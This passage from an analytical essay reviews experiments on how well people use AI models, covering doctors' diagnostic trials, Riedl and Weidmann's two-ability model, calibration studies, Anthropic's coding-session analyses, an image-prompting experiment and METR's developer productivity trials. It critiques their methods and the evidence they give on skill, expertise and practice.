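| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On Set C, novices with models scored about half as much as a model working alone. They would have scored higher by copying its answers, if they had known which model to trust. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This complicates the idea of elicitation skill a bit, since people sometimes do best by accepting the model's answer unchanged.

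The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. They also tested the models alone with a plain prompt and no worked examples. Better elicitation might have raised those scores, so the novices' lead may be due as much to how the models were tested as to what the novices contributed.

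On one long task set, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had given every participant a published paper containing the key method, which left less for a model to add.

The comparison with the experts shows that, on some written tests, people without the relevant training can outscore people who have it when only the untrained group has models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult a model or a colleague. No group of experts used models, so the experiment leaves open whether expertise helps a person who has one. Experts with the same models and generous time limits as the untrained group might have beaten everyone.

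Although Zhang and colleagues chose novices who lacked experience in biology, some of them had previously worked on prompts or on testing models. Their experience with AI may have made up for their lack of biology expertise, but the headline comparison doesn't separate them from the other novices.

### Doctors with a chatbot

An early trial suggested that doctors can also fail to use a model well, so missing medical knowledge may not be the whole problem in the study by Bean and colleagues. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

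*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which the median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The plausible range for the true effect of having GPT-4 ran from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The researchers suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they didn't test any of these explanations. *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*, a news report on the trial, adds that many doctors used the chatbot like a search engine and asked it short questions, while the researchers had written sophisticated prompts for the standalone test. The 92% therefore partly reflected the researchers' prompting, and the trial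 was closer to a test of operators than the phrase "model alone" suggests, because it compared doctors who had to improvise with researchers who had prepared.

Later trials went better. For *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), much the same team asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to choose, rather than what was wrong. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. In the diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 had, if anything, taken slightly less time than the others. Perhaps the management questions gave the doctors in the later trial more reason to think the answer over with the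 model, but they may also have just spent the extra time reading.

*From Tool to Teammate* followed up the disappointing 2024 result by testing whether a better way of working together would help with diagnosis itself, using a GPT-4 customised for collaboration. The doctor and the model each assessed the case separately, and the model then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. In one version the doctor saw the model's opinion first, and in the other the doctor answered before seeing it. Doctors in both versions did better than doctors with conventional sources, and neither group did significantly worse than the model alone.

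In this trial, it made no significant difference whether doctors read the model's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. Order could matter because a doctor who reads the answer first may accept its mistakes, while one who commits to a diagnosis first may defend it against good advice. Both versions addressed the two losses that Bean and colleagues found, because they gave the model the full case and showed doctors where it disagreed with them. Doctors did not have to write a good prompt or spot the disagreements themselves.

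### What a shortfall says about skill

An assisted score below the standalone score shows that the people in a study, on average, got less from a model than somebody could have. In the study by Bean and colleagues, participants had the scenario in front of them, and typing all of it into the chat along with the question would usually have produced a relevant condition. Real patients have no such text to copy. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical tests for starting from cases that somebody has already written up. Part of what looks like poor use of a model is the difficulty of turning a vague complaint into a clear description, a step the standalone test leaves out.

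Premise 1 says that results vary widely between operators, and an average shortfall isn't enough to show that. The average could be just as low if every participant were equally skilled and lost the same amount. The conversations do hint at some variation. One user, whose scenario described the symptoms of a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted them, corrected it and reached the right answer. But each person completed at most two scenarios, which is too few to tell whether a user was skilled or lucky.

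People may also have done badly for reasons other than a lack of skill, such as distrust. Some doctors dismissed correct suggestions, and 83.1% of the novices with models in the study by Zhang and colleagues tried to verify what the models told them. Checking is sensible when a model is often wrong, but it hurts results when the model is usually right and the person can't tell its correct answers from its mistakes. Knowing how far to trust a model on a given task might count as a skill, but a general dislike of taking advice from machines would lower a person's score in the same way.

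Fatigue and lack of interest are harder to rule out. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to assess a fictional person's illness. Someone with real chest pain would probably write a longer first message. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and some may have stopped trying well before time ran out.

The rival explanation with the best evidence is the interface. In the *SymptomAI* experiment, similar users got better diagnoses when the chatbot asked the questions, and the doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* did well once the software organised the exchange. These designs arguably did work that a skilled user would have done unprompted, which would mean that the skill is real but software can easily replace it. Training people might also close some of the gap.

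None of these trials separated skill from these other factors. Doing so would require giving many people the same model, the same interface and a good reason to try, then having each person do enough tasks to show whether the same people consistently do better.

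## Is skill with AI separate from knowing the subject?

Premise 2 is that differences between people's results reflect a skill distinct from credentials and domain expertise. To test this, researchers need the same people to do similar tasks with and without a model. If the people who do best alone also do best with AI, by similar margins, subject knowledge explains the results without a separate skill with AI.

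In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) made this comparison using a public set of answers that other researchers had collected. The 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. Each answered at least three alone, then nine more with a chatbot, which was randomly either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Participants earned ten cents per correct answer.

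People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and access to Llama by 16. (Their 2025 preprint had put the gains at 29 and 23 points.) People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, unlike the participants in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. But these questions were easier to give to a model than the medical task, because each came fully written out with a short list of possible answers.

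### One ability alone, another with AI

Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing organisations use to compare people who answered different questions. The models assign each question a difficulty, β, and each person an ability, θ. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two and is 50% when they are equal.

For work with AI, each person gets a second ability, κ. Each question also gets an adjustment, γ, because a chatbot makes some questions much easier and others hardly easier at all:

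chance of a correct answer alone = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

chance of a correct answer with AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−(κ − (β + γ))))

About 20 people answered each question, roughly five alone and 15 with AI. This overlap lets the statistical model separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it.

Suppose Marta, the invented bookkeeper, and Tom, the invented machine-learning researcher, face the same physics question. Its difficulty is 0.5 and its adjustment for AI is −0.5, so its difficulty with AI is 0. Tom remembers more physics, but Marta is better at using chatbots.

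| | Ability alone (θ) | Chance alone | Ability with AI (κ) | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1.5 | 73% | 1.8 | 86% |
| Marta | 0 | 38% | 2.4 | 92% |

Marta and Tom both do better with AI, but Marta overtakes Tom. A model with only one ability per person could not describe this, because whoever was ahead without AI would also have to be ahead with it.

To test whether real people behave like this, Riedl and Weidmann fitted one version of the model with a single ability per person and another with two, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The two-ability version was clearly better at predicting answers left out of the fitting. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, where 1 would mean that solo ability predicts ability with AI perfectly and 0 would mean that it doesn't predict it at all.

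That figure probably makes the two abilities look more separate than they are, because three solo answers reveal little about anyone. Some participants had answered six questions alone, in two rounds of three, and for them the correlation was 0.64. Even the two solo rounds correlated at only 0.82 with each other. If abilities follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, these correlations imply how often two people picked at random would swap places:

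| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and with AI, all participants | 0.34 | 39% |
| Alone and with AI, people with six solo answers | 0.64 | 28% |
| First and second solo rounds | 0.82 | 19% |

Some pairs swap places just because the questions are new, even without AI. The fairest measure of a separate skill is therefore the modest rise from 19% to 28%. The plausible ranges for those two correlations also overlap (0.48 to 0.79 with AI, 0.61 to 0.98 without). But the two-ability version predicted better in this smaller group too, so the second ability is probably real.

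Skill with AI seems to involve more than willingness to copy the chatbot's answer. If that were all it was, people should gain nothing on questions that the chatbot usually gets wrong. They did gain on those questions, though less than on the others, and the people who gained most on one kind of question tended to gain most on the other.

People also showed some judgement about when to defer to the chatbot. Some participants wrote down their own answer before consulting it, and Riedl and Weidmann identified 1,395 cases where either the person or the chatbot was probably right, but not both. Someone who stuck with their own answer 60% of the time, regardless of who was right, would keep 60% of their own correct answers and adopt 40% of the chatbot's correct answers, for a total of 100%. The participants' two rates added up to 147%.

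But that judgement could come from knowing the subject. Many people can follow a physics argument, and spot a bad one, without being able to produce one. A solo quiz doesn't measure this kind of knowledge, so the second ability may include some subject knowledge. The participants were also members of the public, not physicists, so we can't infer much from the quiz about how working experts compare.

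### Guessing what the chatbot knows

Riedl and Weidmann attribute the second ability to theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows, believes or wants. Earlier research found that it predicts how well people work in teams. With a chatbot, it might mean realising that the model has no access to a diagram, or that the prompt should include how much physics the user has studied.

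The researchers had GPT-4.1 score each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this reasoning. Messages scored higher if the user explained their level of knowledge, asked whether the chatbot could be wrong, or corrected a misunderstanding. They scored lower if the user wrote "answer this question" without including the question, or typed keywords as if using a search engine.

People who scored higher on this reasoning did better with AI, after accounting for how well they did alone. The scores did not reliably predict solo performance. They did predict the quality of the chatbot's replies, while solo ability did not. When a person showed more of this reasoning than usual on a question, the replies to that question tended to be better.

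This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimated link with solo performance was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero, and the extra effect with AI only narrowly excluded zero. More importantly, the scores come from the prompts. As Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, a clear, complete prompt would produce a better reply whether or not its writer had thought about what information the chatbot had. The first set of scores even gave credit for greetings and thanks, though a stricter version that ignored them gave a stronger result.

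The researchers controlled for several factors, including the length, spelling and complexity of people's messages and how far they strayed from the question's original wording. The further they strayed, the worse the replies were. On a quiz like this, pasting in the question is often good technique, and it takes very little insight into anyone's mind.

Riedl and Weidmann doubt that the scores simply reflect experience with chatbots, because experience doesn't change from one question to the next. This is a fair argument about variation within one person's messages, but practice could still explain the differences between people.

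### Knowing how good you are

A person can also do worse by misjudging whether to trust the AI or themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, studied this with a task that involved no prompting. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, a randomly chosen group also saw an AI's estimate. This group knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

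Caplin and colleagues measured two things on the photographs without AI help. Ability was the share of faces that a person put on the correct side of 21. Calibration was how closely their confidence matched that share:

calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|

A perfectly calibrated person scores 0. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right only 70% of the time scores −20 percentage points, and so does someone who is only 70% sure but right 90% of the time. Nearly 80% of the participants were overconfident.

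The AI raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated (roughly the difference between an average person and someone better calibrated than five in six people) gained an extra 1.4 points. People with low ability and good calibration gained nearly 10 points, while those with high ability and poor calibration gained the least, which the paper estimates at under 3 points.

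A made-up example shows why. Suppose a doorman judges whether people are over 21 correctly 70% of the time but is 90% sure of his answers, and his AI assistant is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, it is the AI in 63% of cases (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, against 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). But the doorman thinks he is wrong only 10% of the time, so he estimates that the AI is right in just 31% of disagreements (0.08 against 0.18). Given that estimate, it makes sense for him to keep his own answer every time, so he stays at 70% accuracy when copying the AI would have given him 80%.

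The real participants made much the same mistake. In their online appendix, Caplin and colleagues separate the photographs the AI got right from those it got wrong. More confident people gained less from the AI when it was right. They also seemed to lose less when it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. Since the AI was right about three times in four, overconfidence hurt more than it helped. About 68% of the people who had the AI's help would have done better by copying it every time.

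Calibration made no clear difference to people who worked without AI. It resembles a separate skill in that it helps only when there is advice to accept or reject. But people who were bad at judging ages also tended to be bad at judging their own ability, so calibration isn't entirely separate from ability. Knowing the limits of your knowledge is arguably also part of being an expert.

The participants were ordinary people recruited online, so the result may not apply to real experts. If it does, it could explain why some of the doctors in the early GPT-4 trial might have dismissed correct suggestions, but nobody measured how well those doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. A specialist who is better than the AI loses little by ignoring it. The people at risk are those who used to be better than the AI, or who are better at most of their job and assume they are better at the rest.

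### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more in ordinary work, where the user has to decide what the problem is, than with quizzes and photographs, which present the same complete problem to everyone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

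Anthropic's researchers did not read the sessions or question the users. They had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on five levels from novice to expert. It looked for three signals:

- how precisely the user framed directions
- what the user asked Claude to verify
- whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user

The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task at hand, not their career. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Marta would probably count as an expert while building a bookkeeping tool, even if she had never written code, because she would know which rules the tool had to enforce and notice when it broke one. Tom could write the code himself but might well rate as a novice.

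The model also judged whether users achieved their goals. The stricter measure, verified success, also required at least one piece of hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions with no clear goal. It then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and the user's broad occupational group.

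| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit. Above intermediate, the differences are at most five points on any of these measures. The difference in sessions that ran into trouble may be larger than the table shows, because the experts' sessions involved more valuable and probably harder work.

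A coding background mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. On the looser measure, the two groups were almost level, at 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, though Anthropic suspects this may be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

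The model also inferred occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, but could do so in only about 70% of sessions. A biologist who chooses to use Claude Code may have been programming for years, so working outside software doesn't mean someone can't code. Software engineers may also take on harder projects. The narrow gap is therefore better evidence that job titles are a poor guide to success with these tools than that knowing how to code doesn't help.

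Riedl and Weidmann found that people with the lowest solo ability gained the most from AI. This is consistent with novices doing worst, because people can gain the most and still have the lowest final results. In the quiz, too, people who did better alone usually scored higher with AI, although the spread between people shrank. Anthropic has no record of what its users could have done without Claude, so it can't measure their gains. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time with Claude might almost never have succeeded without it, while an expert might have finished much of the work anyway.

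### The trouble with judging expertise from prompts

A serious weakness of Anthropic's expertise rating is that two of its three signals, precise directions and well-chosen checks, are also what one would expect from somebody good at using AI. Of two accountants who know the same amount about accounting, one might ask Claude to "sort out the reconciliation" while the other lists the accounts, the rules and the exceptions. The second would get a higher rating because the transcript contains only the knowledge that people thought to write down, and deciding to write it down is a large part of elicitation skill.

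The measure of success makes this worse. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and also makes it more likely that the transcript will contain a passing test, which counts as hard evidence of success. Some of the gap in verified success could therefore arise even if the code were no better. This can't be the whole story, because partial success requires no such evidence, and novices still fell short of it in 23% of sessions, against 8 or 9% for users at intermediate level or above. But the same model judged that outcome from the same transcript, and a session that goes smoothly may make the user look more competent. (The third signal could push the other way, since users have more to correct when Claude does badly.)

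Riedl and Weidmann's scores for theory of mind have the same problem in reverse. In both studies, a language model read people's messages and inferred something about their minds. A message like "leave out transfers between our own accounts, and check December, because the bank changed its format" could count in Riedl and Weidmann's study as evidence that the user understands what the AI doesn't know, and in the other study as evidence that the user understands bookkeeping. Both inferences would be right, so neither study's scores can show how much of the user's success comes from each kind of understanding.

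Separating skill with AI from subject knowledge requires a measure of expertise taken outside the conversation. Riedl and Weidmann have one, because people in their data also answered questions without AI. Their estimate of two abilities is therefore more convincing than their explanation of the second, skill with AI. Researchers could also follow the same users through familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Someone who writes good requests about accounting but poor ones about Rust probably just knows accounting better, while someone who writes good requests in every subject probably has skill with AI, perhaps built up through practice.

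*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that treated domain knowledge and AI literacy as separate traits in people who used a GPT model to understand a building's energy use. Of the 20 outcomes, only the rate at which people identified appliances differed significantly between groups, and AI literacy accounted for the difference. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the experiment provides very little evidence either way, despite its good design.

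Outsiders could also check Anthropic's approach on public data. Many of Anthropic's example transcripts come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to share. The collection links the sessions to the resulting code, so a researcher could judge success from the code and expertise from a developer's earlier work, without using the prompts for either. However, the developers are early adopters of these tools, so the collection probably contains few real novices.

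### How much of premise 2 survives

The part of premise 2 about credentials is fairly well supported. Among people who choose to use a coding tool, those without software jobs do nearly as well as those who work in software. Occupation is only one kind of credential, though, and none of these studies compared users by degree, publications or seniority.

The part about domain expertise holds only in a weaker form. The low success rate of Anthropic's novices is evidence against the strongest version, in which a good operator could get excellent results in any subject, including one they know nothing about. Poor prompting may explain part of that rate, but somebody still has to know what a correct result would look like. Solo ability also still helped people in Riedl and Weidmann's quiz, though a given advantage in solo ability was worth only about half as much with AI as without.

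The more defensible claim is that people with similar knowledge of a subject still differ in how much they get from a model. By Riedl and Weidmann's most cautious estimate, solo ability does not predict at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with AI. Some of that variation may reflect knowledge that their quiz missed. But the calibration results also suggest that subject knowledge isn't the only thing that matters, because equally able people gained different amounts from identical advice.

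This suggests choosing people to work with a model first for their working knowledge of the subject, then for their skill with AI, and then for deeper specialisation. That order is partly a guess, because it assumes that differences in AI skill among competent people matter more than the small step from intermediate to expert, and no study here measured both in the same people.

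## What practice with the tools adds

Premise 3 is that people build skill with AI by using it. The cleanest test would be to give half of a large group several months of regular practice, keep the other half from using models, then set everyone the same new tasks with the same model. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The available studies cover a single sitting, compare long-time users with new ones, or measure something else and happen to record how much practice people had.

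### Ten attempts at copying a picture

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to recreate a target picture by typing descriptions into an image generator. Each person got one of 15 pictures and up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The generator had no memory of earlier attempts, but participants could scroll back through them and could always see the target.

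The experiment ran in December 2023, and the analysis covers 1,893 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Participants didn't know which they had. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target image. They measured similarity by using a neural network to convert the images into lists of numbers, then comparing the lists.

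People with plain DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, on a scale where identical images score 1. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, Jahani and colleagues "replayed" them, which means they ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. If Q is the average score, "old prompts" are those people wrote while using DALL-E 2, and "new prompts" are those people wrote while using DALL-E 3, then:

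model part = Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, old prompts) = 0.0084

prompt part = Q(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) = 0.0079

The two parts add up to the total gain of 0.0164, apart from rounding, because the score for old prompts on DALL-E 3 cancels out. The model accounts for about 51% of the gain and the prompts for about 48%.

| Gain over old prompts on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
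|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | – | 0.0084 |
| New prompts | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The even split depends on changing the model first and the prompts second. In the other order, the new prompts would account for only 0.0020 of the gain (about 12%, statistically indistinguishable from zero) and the model for the remaining 0.0144. Either order is valid, but the longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them, so the "half" is best read as the share of the gain people would lose by keeping their old prompts after an upgrade.

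The estimate that prompts account for half the gain is also uncertain. The paper's significance test implies a plausible range for the prompt part of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total. The total gain is small, at 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random attempt with DALL-E 3 would beat a random attempt with DALL-E 2 only about 55% of the time.

Still, people who had no instruction and didn't know which model they were using adapted to it within 25 minutes by looking at its outputs. That supports premise 3, although newcomers will soon catch up with experienced users if the skill takes only 25 minutes to learn. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters "weren't software engineers" but people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language. Most people who can do that learned it long before they used an image generator.

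Jahani and colleagues report that weaker performers gained more from the better model, while the benefit of adapting prompts did not differ significantly between weak and strong performers. But the two estimated patterns are almost the same. With each step up the performance ranking, the gain from the better model shrinks by 0.000059 and the gain from adapting prompts shrinks by 0.000056. Adapting prompts may well have helped weaker performers more too, because the estimate for prompts differs only in being less precise.

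Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the better model. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which might make a prettier picture but not a closer copy. Results from a 2023 rewriter are little evidence of what current models could do, but software still sometimes misjudges what the user wants.

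### Six months with Claude

The largest body of evidence on longer practice comes from Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026), which draws on one million conversations from a week in February 2026. It compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone who had joined since. Its main finding is that the longer-standing users had a "10% higher success rate".

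Behind this are three regressions, which estimate the gap in success between the two groups with more and more adjustments:

- With no adjustment, long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.
- Comparing people only within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing specific companies, reduced the gap to about 3 points.
- Adjusting as well for the model, the type of use and the user's country raised it to about 4 points.

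The 10% is probably a relative figure. If newcomers succeed in about half of their conversations, a gain of 5 points is a 10% improvement, and the two adjusted gaps are improvements of 6% and 8%. Anthropic adds, correctly, that differences in tasks and countries don't explain the association, though they seem to explain a little of it. Reading the headline as 10 percentage points would overstate the adjusted gap by a factor of two or three.

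Even the 3 or 4 points may not come from practice. Anthropic acknowledges that people who chose to sign up early may have been more technically able to begin with. It also can't see the people who signed up a year ago and gave up. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, and nobody ever improves. If 29 of the less successful half leave within six months, the average among those who remain rises from 50% to 54%, a gain as large as the one Anthropic found.

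Anthropic's measure is also biased in the other direction, which would hide some of the benefit of practice. It counts time since signing up, not time spent using Claude, so somebody who opened an account in 2024 and tried it twice counts as a long-standing user. Some newcomers to Claude may also have spent years using ChatGPT.

Another limitation is that Claude itself judged success from the conversation. Long-standing users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude over a piece of work and less likely to hand over a task outright. A longer exchange may give more chances to fix problems, which would improve the user's results, but it also gives Claude more signs that the user is satisfied, which could raise measured success without improving the results.

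Anthropic could settle much of this by following the same people from their first week to their sixth month and checking a sample of the results against something other than Claude's ratings. For now, 3 to 5 points is a fair estimate of how much better long-standing users do, but it is unreliable as a measure of how much they learned.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's first trial with programmers avoided some of these problems by using random assignment and measuring how long tasks took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used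 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off than the developers. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference, and the slowdown didn't vary much with how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, at least up to 50 hours.

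METR's original analysis shows a speedup of about 25% for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that group contained only one developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the group reduces the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

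Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. Becker and colleagues also point out that developers who use AI a lot may get worse at working without it. These developers would then appear to gain more from AI even if their work with it had not improved, because the trial compares each person's tasks done with AI to those done without it.

After finishing the tasks, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is perhaps the more interesting result for premise 3. People trying to copy a picture can see at once whether a new prompt has brought them closer, but a programmer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. People learn less from practice when the feedback is this poor, and practice could even strengthen a habit that wastes time.

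However, the trial was a hard test for AI because the developers knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. More practice with Cursor might have helped them in unfamiliar code, where they had more to gain.

### METR's newer numbers

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial as an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

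| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers had months more practice, but that may not explain their improvement, because better models and new ways of working arrived over the same period. A participant in the first trial recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that later models needed far less guidance, and this participant may not have been using AI agents at the start. The returning developers also seem to have gained more than the new ones, but the two ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The new developers also worked on a more varied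 set of projects.

METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial probably missed many of the heaviest users, whose results would be the most useful for measuring the effect of practice.

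*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who benefited most. This suggests real but fairly modest differences between people, though again the heaviest users may be missing from the data.

Surveys report much larger gains. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, the median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and three times as fast. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. But the first trial had shown that people judge these gains badly, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions.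 It found public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

The newest figure, from November 30, 2026, compares two Anthropic models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned each of them either the older Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot. Everyone in it used AI, so the 1.8 isn't comparable to the 19% slowdown, which measured the effect of having AI at all.

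### Can the skill be taught?

If hands-on use builds skill only slowly, a course might be quicker. Trials with doctors come closest to testing this. GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses in the 2024 trial, and the researchers suspected poor prompting, which training would be the natural way to fix.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 licensed doctors, all of whom had training in AI. Because every doctor had the training, the trial can't show what the training added. A large benefit from the model could equally come from a better model, or from cases that suited it. Measuring the effect of training takes four groups, with and without training and with and without a model:

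effect of training = (trained with model − trained without model) − (untrained with model − untrained without model)

Suppose trained doctors score 85% with a model and 75% without it, while untrained doctors score 78% and 72%. The model adds 10 points for the trained doctors and 6 for the untrained, so training increases the benefit by 4 points. The other 3 points of the trained doctors' 7-point lead with the model don't come from using it, because they also lead by 3 points without it. The untrained doctors in the 2024 trial, who gained 2 points, can't serve as the comparison group because they saw different cases.

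*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that recruited doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tests the more specific skill of resisting a model's bad advice. It compares doctors who receive some wrong advice from a model with doctors who receive only correct advice, and leaves them free to ignore it. This is a good way to find out whether people who have taken a course can still be misled. But again all the doctors had training, so the trial can't show whether training made them better at resisting bad advice.

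*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that models may help doctors more when combined with AI training or built into a structured way of working. The structured approach has better support, because *From Tool to Teammate* tested a structured exchange and found that it helped doctors without requiring them to prompt well. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned doctors to receive AI training.

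This evidence gives only weak support to the common advice that companies should invest in AI training. MIT Sloan concludes from the picture experiment that companies should invest in both training and experimentation. The results support experimentation, but none of the participants received any training. METR gave its first group of developers live instruction in Cursor and occasional feedback, and they were still slower with AI than without it, although there was no untrained group for comparison.

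### What there is to learn

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Siddharth Suri, another of the researchers behind the picture experiment, explains why prompting is hard. People don't always know what they want until they see a result, and they often express it less clearly than they think. The model may misunderstand even a clear request. A prompt is also usually much richer than a few search keywords. Practice should help with all of these difficulties, but most directly with the model's misunderstandings, which people can't predict until they have seen some.

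The METR developers' notes suggest that one thing experience might teach is where a model is likely to fail. A developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work, thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. Another said that AI had no chance of beating the person who maintains a very specialised part of a project. A developer who knew both in advance could use AI for the first task and skip it for the second.

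Experience can also teach people what a model needs to be told. One developer described a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software, which the model had no way of knowing about. Marta, the invented bookkeeper, would learn the same lesson the first time her program deleted a payment as a duplicate when there were really two identical invoices, and she would mention such invoices the next time. But the METR developer also said this kind of background is very hard to give to a model.

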